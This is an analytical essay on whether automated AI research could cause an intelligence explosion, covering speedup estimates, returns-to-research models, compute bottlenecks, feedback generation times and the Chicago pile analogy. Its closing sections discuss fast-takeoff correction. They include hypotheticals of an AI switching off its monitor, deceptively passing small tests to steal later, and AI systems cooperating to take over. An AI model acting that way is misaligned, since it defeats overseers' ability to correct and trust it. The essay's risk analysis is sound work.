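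In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

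### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra explains why AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall rate of progress.

AI models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers improve the software to get more out of that compute. Suppose each had contributed half of the earlier progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, researchers must improve the software three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If software had contributed two-thirds, they would have to improve it 2.5 times as fast.

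Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, so that

research output = √(labor × experimental compute)

With the same amount of experimental compute, tripling output requires nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and its cause, Cotra estimates that labor would have to increase four to nine times. Easy discoveries would then run out faster, so maintaining the pace would take still more labor. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times as much, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in a day. Hiring ten times as many researchers would not have the same effect, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

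Some Anthropic staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial published in July 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but it's not clear that people have become better at judging how much they help.

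Anthropic's staff reported becoming about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and in April 2026 the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, arguing that people working forty times as fast would make progress much more than twice as fast.

The estimate depends heavily on how much labor matters compared with compute. In Cotra's formula, research output grows with the square root of labor (an exponent of 0.5), so tripling output requires nine times as much labor. If the exponent were 0.3, it would require 39 times as much.

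### When a speedup would sustain itself

Twice the old rate is not yet an intelligence explosion. Progress might stay at the new rate, or each speedup might help bring about a larger one. Economists who study innovation often describe the growth of a technology with an equation that Chan and colleagues apply to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the quality of AI software. If *A* doubles, developers can get the same result with half the compute. d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* is improving at a given time, *L* is the amount of research labor, and the constant δ sets the overall speed.

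The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much additional labor helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labor doubles the rate of improvement. It is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0, the same amount of labor always improves the software by the same percentage each year. If β is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last.

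Now suppose that AI does all the research. If *C* is the compute available for running AI researchers, better software lets the same chips do the work of more of them. We can then write *L* = *CA*, in suitable units. Chips take a long time to make, so we hold *C* fixed and put *CA* in place of *L*:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(λ+1−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage rate of growth:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

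Everything on the right is constant except *A*. The ratio *r* = λ/β is called the returns to research effort. As the software improves, the growth rate rises if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

Each doubling of research labor is enough to keep the software improving at a constant rate for *r* more doublings. Under full automation, each doubling of the software also doubles the labor. If *r* is above 1, that is more labor than the next software doubling needs to keep the same pace, so it takes less time than the last one.

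Chan and colleagues illustrate acceleration with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the one before. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. For comparison, the last two columns of the table use λ = 0.71 with the same β, which makes *r* about 0.7, so each doubling takes 23% longer than the last.

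| Doubling | Time it takes, *r* = 1.4 | Total time | Time it takes, *r* = 0.7 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 3.4 months | 7.9 months | 5.5 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.6 months | 6.8 months | 16.9 months |
| 5 | 1.5 months | 14.1 months | 10.3 months | 36 months |
| 9 | 16 days | 17.3 months | 24 months | 107 months |

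If *r* is 1.4, progress is more than ten times as fast as today after about 17 months, so what would now take a year takes around five weeks. The formula reaches infinity after 19 months. In reality, *r* must eventually drop below 1 because software can't improve beyond physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

With *r* at 0.7, the ninth doubling takes two years, but the software has still become 512 times as efficient in nine years. Whether *r* is above or below 1 shows whether automated research would accelerate without more chips, but it is a poor guide to how capable AI would be by the time progress slowed.

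### Why estimates of the feedback disagree

The most cited range for *r* comes from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Using historical data from three areas of AI research, they found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues list the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three areas the data are compatible with either acceleration or fading.

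Some of the uncertainty comes from measuring labor. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each area. This leaves out people in neighboring fields whose ideas helped, but a broader count would include many who contributed nothing. Either mistake can distort *r* if the number of people counted grew at a different rate from the number who contributed.

A more serious problem is that compute grew rapidly throughout the period. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have depended on larger training runs, as with the transformer. *r* could therefore be lower when the supply of chips is fixed, as the condition for acceleration assumes.

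Other omissions could make the estimates too low. The estimates mostly cover pre-training and leave out improvements to later stages of training and to the tools that models use. The calculation also treats better AI as equivalent to more researchers. A much better researcher may have ideas that no number of average researchers would have, in which case a gain in ability would contribute more to research than the calculation assumes.

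Even a perfect estimate from past data might not apply to AI systems that do AI research. Researchers have tested equations like this one on industries where labor or output grew by a few percent a year. Nobody has observed a research field whose labor force doubles every few months, and some problems have to be solved one after another, no matter how many researchers work on them.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, tried to account for this uncertainty in a 2025 forecast. Their model combined *r* with guesses about how much full automation would initially speed up research and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. These percentages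 are more informed opinion than measurement, because each input is partly a judgment.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill, reach a more skeptical conclusion about the present in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they answer different questions. Ho and Whitfill's range describes what would happen after AI had taken over all the research, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already useful enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the work.

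Their model adds up two kinds of feedback. Existing software makes further improvements easier or harder to find, and it also makes AI more capable, which helps with the research. In the notation used above, progress accelerates without more people or chips if

(1 − β) + λ*s* > 1

where *s* is the percentage by which effective labor rises when software improves by 1%. Under full automation *s* is 1, and the condition becomes λ > β again. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, *s* would have to be at least 0.72. If half of a company's effective labor came from people and did not grow, *s* would be only about 0.5, so progress would not accelerate even though *r* is 1.4.

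Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. If models gain a point every three weeks, as they did between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, 9% per point compounds to a little over a fourfold increase in productivity in a year, while 15% compounds to almost elevenfold.

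The team calls this a rough calculation and finds that the gain per point has been increasing. It also distinguishes narrow abilities from broad ones. AI could become much better at finding cheaper ways to train models without improving as much at other work, so acceleration inside AI companies would have less effect outside them. AI might even get better at only some kinds of algorithmic improvement, and the other kinds would then slow the loop.

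Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, is more doubtful. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the feedback is five to ten times too weak to produce an intelligence explosion. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it is only 1.7 times too weak (9% against 15%). A moderate improvement in AI's usefulness for research might therefore be enough to make the loop sustain itself by their figures, but Naam's would require a far larger one.

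Both estimates came out in September 2026, before METR's assessment. METR's result shows that AI was helping Anthropic more than many people had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But the result doesn't prove Naam wrong, because Anthropic's compute was still growing, and even a weak feedback loop can raise the rate of progress while compute grows. Naam's view would be hard to defend if progress kept accelerating after compute and staff had stopped growing.

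Lifland and colleagues, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, have already changed their forecasts. They calculate that AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 could do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Cotra observes that if the speedup compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation assumes that the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself, which is disputed.

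### Could more researchers make up for a lack of experiments?

The equation for *r* leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. This could be a serious omission, because full automation might increase labor enormously while the number of chips hardly changes.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands of people in that role. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, each day. In a test on AI research problems, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate treats as a day's work for one researcher. It also assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all of this compute for research instead of serving customers.

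What 20 million researchers could achieve depends on how easily they can do without additional experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high if one input can easily replace another. Suppose labor and experiments start out equally important and the amount of experimental compute stays fixed. A standard formula then gives these increases in research output:

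| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor | 10,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (labor replaces experiments fairly easily) | 4.3 times | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 (labor is a poor replacement) | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2.0 times |

In the bottom row, no amount of labor can more than double the output, because the researchers would have plenty of ideas but no means of testing them. The difference between the rows is noticeable with ten times the labor and becomes very large with the amount of labor that full automation would make possible.

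Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite answers from two reasonable statistical models. When they counted only total compute, labor appeared to be a good replacement for it. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest AI models, progress appeared to require both labor and compute. The effects are hard to separate because the sample was small and the companies' staff and compute had mostly grown together.

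The disagreement is about how large a useful experiment has to be. If researchers can test an idea on a small model, the same chips can run more and more tests as training becomes more efficient. But if they must test it on a model close in size to the best current one, efficiency helps less, because the company will also want to train more powerful models, and experiments at that new scale need as much computing power as before.

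There is some evidence for both possibilities. Researchers have long used small training runs, sometimes very small ones, to predict how well larger ones will perform, and AI might find better ways to do this. It might also invent methods that require less compute, or find improvements by reasoning alone, as Claude did with 3SUM. But many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

Chan and colleagues also consider other limits. Developers may run short of human-written text after 2028, but AI research can generate much of its own data because an agent can make a change and measure the result. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and long training runs take time even when labor is plentiful. Chan and colleagues found little direct evidence on how much any of these limits would matter.

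METR saw some of Anthropic's evidence on bottlenecks and, Lorica reports, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the most pessimistic row of the table, at least for the near future, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding also concerns a company whose compute was growing, so it can't show what would happen if the supply of chips stayed the same.

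An AI company could measure the elasticity more directly by experiment. It could give several similar teams the same compute for experiments but different numbers of AI researchers, and give other teams the same number of AI researchers but different amounts of compute. It would then test the teams' discoveries at full scale. According to the table, ten times the labor should produce between 1.8 and 4.3 times as much progress, a difference that a trial with enough teams could detect. This is a version of Yudkowsky's windfall test, with the advantage that the company can later withdraw the extra resources.

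A separate experiment could measure how small a useful test can be. Researchers would try many changes to a training method on models of different sizes, and record how well the results at each size predicted which changes helped the largest model. They would need to repeat this as the largest models grew. If the smallest reliable test stayed about the same size, labor could replace a lot of compute, but if it grew in proportion to the largest models, a fixed supply of chips could stop an intelligence explosion.

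Both experiments would be expensive because confirming their results requires full-scale training runs. Companies could provide cheaper evidence from their existing records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

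## How fast each feedback loop runs, and what carries over to software

The equation behind *r* assumes that each improvement helps AI researchers as soon as they find it. In practice, a company has to test the improvement, and often train a new model, before benefiting from it. The generation time is how long one full cycle of the feedback loop takes. It was about a minute for a compiler that compiles itself, 22 minutes for AlphaGo Zero and several years for a computer chip.

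### The first nuclear reactor

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, and grows if each is larger. Yudkowsky has often used Fermi's Chicago pile to show how small the difference between the two can be. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) recounts Fermi's calculation that the reaction would go from dying out to growing between the 56th and 57th layers of graphite and uranium. With the 57th layer in place, each generation was 1.0006 times as large as the last.

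At that rate, the number of neutrons doubles every 1,155 generations or so. How long this takes depends entirely on the length of a generation. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a training handbook from the US Department of Energy, works through an example. In its reactor, 99.35% of neutrons are "prompt", meaning that they emerge at once, and they complete a generation in 0.00005 seconds. The other 0.65% are delayed and take 12.5 seconds on average. The average generation time is then

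0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.0813 seconds

Fewer than one neutron in a hundred is delayed, but the delayed ones account for almost all of the average.

Prompt neutrons take longer in some reactors than in others. In a reactor with a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons down, they take about a thousandth of a second, according to *Criticality and time constants* (Craig, 2006).

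| Neutrons included | Generation time | Time to double at 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and delayed, rounded figure | 0.1 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Prompt and delayed, DOE example | 0.0813 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Prompt only, Craig | 0.001 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Prompt only, DOE example | 0.00005 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

Without the delayed neutrons, a graphite pile with the same multiplication factor would have doubled its output about once a second. Yudkowsky has elsewhere given a doubling time of a tenth of a second, which would require each neutron generation to last about a ten-thousandth of a second.

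Descriptions of Chicago Pile-1 give a doubling time of one to two minutes. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, reports that the output doubled about every minute, but also gives a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. Physicists often use this term for the time something takes to grow by a factor of 2.7, which would mean a doubling every 83 seconds. The official US history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, defines relaxation time as the doubling time. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, uses a doubling time of two minutes and finds that output rose 16,000-fold during the 28-minute run. Doubling every minute would have raised output 270 million-fold.

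The delayed neutrons slowed the reaction only because it couldn't continue without them. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times the size of the last, but only 99.35% of the neutrons were prompt. Prompt neutrons alone would therefore have multiplied by about 0.994 per generation, and the reaction would have died out. If the team had raised the multiplication factor by roughly another 0.6%, prompt neutrons could have sustained the reaction, and the delay would no longer have restrained it. AI research also combines fast and slow steps, and the slow ones set the pace only if the fast ones can't sustain improvement on their own.

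The analogy is weak in other respects. As the pile grew, Fermi's team regularly calculated a number that would reach zero at the critical size. It was 390 at 15 layers, 70 at 45 and 9.5 at 54, so the team could see the critical point approaching. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. Yudkowsky concedes that a self-improving AI would not grow as smoothly as a uranium pile, because each discovery is different from the last. One reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* added that Fermi had a precise theory, while Yudkowsky had only a general warning that past trends can break.

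### When feedback can lead to infinite growth

Generation time and doubling time are easy to confuse. In the pile, the generation time was about a tenth of a second and the doubling time was one to two minutes. Ord points out that a loop that takes one second and doubles its output has the same doubling time as one that takes two seconds and quadruples it. But only the generation time determines whether growth can reach infinity at a fixed date.

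Most models of an intelligence explosion use a smooth equation such as

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*

Here *A* is the AI's ability and *k* sets the overall speed. In Chan and colleagues' notation, the exponent *p* equals 1 + λ − β, so *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* is. When both are above 1, the equation gives infinite ability at a fixed date.

A smooth equation assumes that every tiny gain feeds back immediately. This is a good approximation when the steps are short. If a microphone stands 30 meters from a loudspeaker, the feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, and people hardly notice them. The steps in AI research can last months. Ord therefore treats growth as a series of rounds, each with its own length and its own gain, and proves that ability becomes infinite at a fixed date only if two conditions hold:

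1. The lengths of all the rounds, however many there are, add up to a finite time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

If the first condition fails, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total gain by then is finite. If the second fails, ability never passes a certain level, even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and their combined gains raise ability past any level.

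A loop with a minimum length therefore cannot produce infinite growth in a finite time, however large its gains. Suppose each round takes a year and adds the square of current ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in five years. The doubling time falls from a year to 34 days, although each round still takes a year. This is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite on every date.

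Ord gives two examples, and ability becomes infinite in a finite time only in the second. In the first, the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, which add up to an unlimited time. Each round multiplies ability by 2 raised to the power of the current ability. If ability starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or just over two years, but it never becomes infinite. In the second example, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, with round *n* lasting 1/*n*^1.01 years, and ability rises by only 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. These rounds add up to about 100.6 years, at which point ability becomes infinite.

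The second example is far less alarming for most of its history, with ability rising by only about 516 after 100 years. So whether growth reaches infinity in theory is a poor guide to how dangerous it would be in practice. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* similarly argues that a process with a limit can still be deadly, just as a supernova is deadly without being infinitely hot.

### What a delay does to the forecasts

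With *r* at 1.4, Chan and colleagues' equation makes AI software infinitely efficient after 19 months. We can add a delay by assuming that AI researchers keep making discoveries but become more productive only when a new model is ready. The table shows the efficiency of the newest finished model, starting from 1, with the rest of the calculation unchanged.

| Months | Gains feed back at once | Every three months | Once a year | Steady doubling every 4.5 months |
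|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 13 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 18 | about 1,900 | 18 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 24 | infinite since month 19 | 107 | 8.7 | 40 |

With three-month rounds, progress is slower than a steady doubling for the first year and overtakes it at about 18 months. It reaches 1,900 about a year later than it would with immediate feedback. With annual rounds, progress is well behind the steady doubling after two years, because the same AI researchers work on increasingly hard problems while they wait for their successors. A delay can therefore greatly affect how much warning people get, even if *r* is well above 1.

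Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could reduce the generation time to nearly zero. He describes a more plausible explosion that happens in phases. At first, people do all the research and ability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, each generation takes less time, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time is as short as it can be, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, the improvements run out and ability levels off.

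Suppose every round doubles ability. The first round takes a year, and each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of three months. Rounds reach that minimum after nearly eight years. By the end of year ten, ability has doubled 23 times, to about 8 million times its starting level. If every round took a year, it would be 1,024 times the starting level, and if there were no minimum, it would be infinite.

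The final phase could begin well short of the best possible intelligence. Ord lists several limits that could come first, including the efficiency of silicon chips, the abilities of neural networks as a type of program, and a lack of training data on some subjects. These phases also rest on the assumption that each round multiplies ability by a similar amount. Even a constant speedup can be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, a decade of progress would arrive every year.

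Outsiders would find it hard to tell which path they were on. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would never become infinite at a fixed date, though many people would expect it to. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period cannot identify the path, because growth may speed up or slow down later.

Some measures can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. The average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite when its success rate rises from 99.9% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on a certain kind of computer task, but the system might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

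### The cases compared

The table compares the main feedback loops, from compilers to AI research. It omits most of the one-off jumps in the AI Impacts survey because they had no feedback loop to time.

| Loop | Generation time | Gain per round | Did the gain improve the improver? | What checked the result | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago pile | About 0.1 seconds | 0.06% | Yes, in proportion | Neutron detectors | Safety rods |
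| Compiler compiling itself | About a minute | 1.5 times in the example, then nothing | Only its speed | Comparing the copies | Its rules never changed |
| AlphaGo Zero | About 22 minutes | Large at first, tiny by day 40 | Its play, but not its learning method | The rules of Go | The learning method ran out of gains |
| Eurisko | About 12 hours between Lenat's edits | Unknown | Occasionally | Simulated battles, and Lenat | Too few useful changes |
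| Computer chips | Two to three years or more | Two to three times as many transistors | Yes, but harder designs used up most of it | Simulations, then tests of real chips | Heat stopped clock speeds, but transistor numbers kept rising |
| Exact algorithms | Years or decades | From under 2% to a millionfold | Rarely | Mathematical proof | No better method existed, or nobody found one |
| AI models used in AI research | Months | About 4 points on Epoch AI's index in three months | Yes, by a disputed amount | Benchmarks and experiments | Still running |

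None of these loops kept getting shorter. The compiler's time fell by a third, but only once, and chip design cycles stayed about the same length. AI research may differ, because people did the slowest thinking in nearly every row and AI could replace them. But there is no historical example of the shrinking generation times that the most extreme forecasts require.

Chips and algorithms were the two fields that improved most over decades, and both took a long time to produce each new generation. AlphaGo Zero is the only fast software feedback loop that made large gains, and it could check every result within minutes.

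### Which steps are fast in software

Copying is the step that software greatly speeds up. Chan and colleagues observe that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. An AI company with a better model can run many copies of it on the chips it already owns. But this removes only the delay that comes after the new model is built.

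Making the model takes longer. Chan and colleagues report that a training run can take three months or more. Even if research, testing and release took no time, a company that trained each model from scratch could complete only about four generations a year. Suppose a company now spends three months on research, three on training and one on testing. Instant research would cut the loop from seven months to four, making it 1.75 times as fast.

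Frequent releases can hide this delay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Claude Mythos Preview, but that doesn't mean Mythos Preview helped design and train Opus 4.7 in that time. A company that starts a three-month run every month can release a model every month, but each model comes from a run that began before the previous two were ready, much as chip companies overlap their projects. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These reports would be more useful than release dates for judging how fast the feedback loop runs.

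Experiments take time too, even when a company has enough chips. Suppose a new training method needs ten three-day experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before, so that together they take a month. A company with ten times as many chips could investigate ten methods in that month, but it would finish any one of them sooner only if the extra chips also made each experiment faster. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, and they might learn enough from small ones to skip some of the larger ones.

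The outside world adds delays that AI companies have little control over. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend on feedback that is slower, less reliable and more expensive than in AI research. AI could therefore improve quickly at AI research but slowly at medicine. Ord raises the possibility that performance would level off in subjects where a computer can't check the answers, even with unlimited computing power.

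The assumption of instant feedback is nearly right for copying a finished model, but wrong for training one from scratch and for any work that has to wait for physical processes. Experiments fall in between, depending on how large they have to be.

### Ways around a long training run

Companies can improve a model without repeating pre-training, the first stage of its training. They can put the same model through several rounds of post-training, the later stage that includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, and use each improved version in their research. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible way around long training runs but say nobody knows how far it can go.

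The rapid progress of reasoning models suggests that post-training can improve models quite far, although companies changed other things at the same time. As companies devote more compute to post-training, those runs may also become long, and post-training would then lose much of its speed advantage.

A second approach is to reduce the compute needed for training. If it falls tenfold each year, as Epoch AI guesses in its article on software progress, a three-month run would take about nine days on the same chips a year later. With the article's range of twofold to fiftyfold, the run would take from about six weeks to less than two days.

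But the shorter run only produces a model as good as the old one. To improve the model as well, a company has to use some of the efficiency gain for more training. Suppose each generation makes training four times as efficient, and the company uses a factor of two to shorten the run and the other factor of two to train a better model. Its runs take three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and so on, so however many it does, they take less than six months in total. If it uses the whole gain to train better models, every run takes three months.

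Companies seem to have preferred better models to shorter training runs so far, since the largest runs still take months after years of efficiency gains. AI researchers might choose shorter runs if that helped them improve faster. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a loop in which AI systems keep reducing the time it takes to train their successors. According to Ord, they don't suggest that this could continue forever, and the training time would probably reach a minimum.

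The third approach changes the software around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, and leaves the model itself unchanged. A scaffold gives the model instructions and tools, stores notes for it, and may make it check its own work. An agent can rewrite its own scaffold, and Ord puts the length of this loop at seconds, compared with months for improving pre-training and decades for developing a successor to the most advanced machines that print circuits on chips.

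Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used repeated search to find improvements that a single answer from Gemini might have missed, but the search did not make Gemini any better at proposing programs. To improve Gemini, Google had to use the results in training a new model, and training is the slow step in the loop.

### Why the fastest loops have gained least from repetition

A uranium pile can repeat the same event indefinitely, because every new neutron can split another atom in the same way. Yudkowsky points out that a programmer can't keep applying the same improvement to the same line of code, and has to invent a new one each time. One discovery can make many others easier, as calculus did, but repeating Newton's steps wouldn't produce a second calculus twice as powerful.

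This is why the compiler's short generation time helped so little. Running a feedback loop faster uses up the available improvements sooner but doesn't increase their number.

Ord expects the same of an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold. It might find some improvements, but it would probably run out of them quickly, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. The model's knowledge and ability to judge ideas would stay the same. If each gain were half as large as the last, the loop would fail Ord's second condition however fast it ran.

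Fast software loops have this weakness for a general reason. A loop is often fast because it changes only a small part of the system and skips the slow work on the rest, and the unchanged parts then limit what it can achieve. Rewriting a scaffold takes seconds partly because nobody retrains the model, and a compiler can rebuild itself in a minute because nobody has to think of a new optimization.

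AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem for hundreds of rounds because each round gave it new games to learn from and improved the network that chose its moves. An AI research system might do the same if its experiments kept producing new information that it could use to improve its own judgment. Post-training comes closer to this than rewriting a scaffold does, because it changes the model itself.

A company could test whether its fast loops depend on the slow one by keeping the same pre-trained model and measuring the gain from each round of AI improvements to everything else. That includes the post-training, the scaffold and the code that runs the model. If each gain were about 70% as large as the one before, the total could never exceed about 3.3 times the first gain, and the company would need a new pre-trained model to go much further. If the gains held steady or grew over many rounds, three-month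 training runs would no longer reliably limit the pace of progress, just as delayed neutrons would have stopped limiting the pace of the reaction in Fermi's pile if he had pushed it a little further.

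## Whether errors could still be corrected during a fast takeoff

While engineers repair a faulty AI system, other people usually go on improving AI. The amount of improvement during the repair is

growth = 2^(correction cycle / doubling time)

Suppose a correction cycle takes three months. Over the long run, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, so at that rate it would grow by about a third before the fix was ready. If capability doubled every week instead, it would double 13 times in those three months and grow about 8,000-fold.

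| Doubling time | Growth during a three-month repair | Repair time that would keep growth to a third |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.35 times | 3 months |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 times | 6½ weeks |
| 1 month | 8 times | 13 days |
| 1 week | 8,192 times | 3 days |

The second row shows METR's rate for models since 2024. The last row shows a hypothetical rate that companies would struggle to reach while training runs take months.

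If progress accelerates, a repair time that is short enough early in the takeoff may be too long later. In the earlier example where *r* is 1.4 and gains feed back at once, AI software becomes 1.6 times as efficient during a three-month repair that begins at the start, 4.2 times as efficient during one that begins after a year, and 35 times as efficient during one that begins after 15 months.

### What 8,000-fold growth would mean for safety

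How much more dangerous a system becomes as its capability grows depends largely on what is being measured, so an 8,000-fold gain does not necessarily make it 8,000 times as dangerous. If the gain is in efficiency, the same chips can do 8,000 times as much work, and rare faults become common. Suppose an AI system leaks private data once in every ten million tasks. A company running 10,000 tasks a day would expect a leak about once every three years. With 8,000 times as many tasks, it would expect about eight a day.

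If the measure is the time horizon, growth of a third takes an AI from six-hour tasks to eight-hour ones. Even that increase could matter a great deal if the longer tasks included switching off the system that monitors the AI. But a harmless fault could stay harmless through any amount of growth.

The formula also assumes that developers keep improving the AI during the repair, since there is no growth if they stop. The number is therefore best understood as how out of date a fix could be when it arrives. Engineers who diagnosed a fault in one system would have to hope that their fix also worked on a much more capable successor.

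### The first critical try

Yudkowsky has a more general argument against relying on trial and error. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means making an AI's goals match what its developers intend. A try is critical if the AI is so capable that a failure of alignment would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from the mistake and build a better version.

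Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker systems. His objection is that they would have to apply those lessons to a system they couldn't safely test. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he compares this to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars by lending people ten dollars. Someone who intends to steal the billion has every reason to return the ten. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

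Yudkowsky treats the deadline as a separate difficulty from having only one critical try. MIRI's list mentions two easier versions of the problem, one with a deadline but unlimited safe retries, and one with a single critical try but unlimited time. He thinks either would gravely threaten humanity. His argument therefore doesn't require a fast takeoff, although a fast takeoff would make the problem worse.

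In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that having only one try is alarming only if failure is reasonably likely. Drinking from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, because the water could contain a deadly poison, but hardly anyone worries about this. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as they did with the moon landing, by practicing under similar but less dangerous conditions. The disagreement is over whether weaker AI systems are similar enough to dangerous ones to provide that practice.

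Carlsmith also questions whether a critical try has to happen. The usual argument assumes that some AI will eventually be able to take over the world by itself. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. But the defenders would probably need powerful AI of their own, and all these systems might be able to take over if they cooperated, which would be harder to prevent.

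### Three ways correction can fail

Correction can fail because AI improves too fast, because a fault stays hidden, or because the damage is permanent. Three of the historical examples in *Irretrievability* show how different these problems are.

In 1940 France expected a German army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest. That would have given the French time to move troops to the border. The Germans came through too quickly for this plan to work, and more time might have saved France.

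NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapors had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes over the eleven-month flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. The probe had passed its tests on Earth, but those tests couldn't fully reproduce eleven months in space, and a slower flight would have given the vapors more time to collect.

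The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive corrections, so the engineers could not fix the mistake no matter how much time they had. More checking before the update might have caught it.

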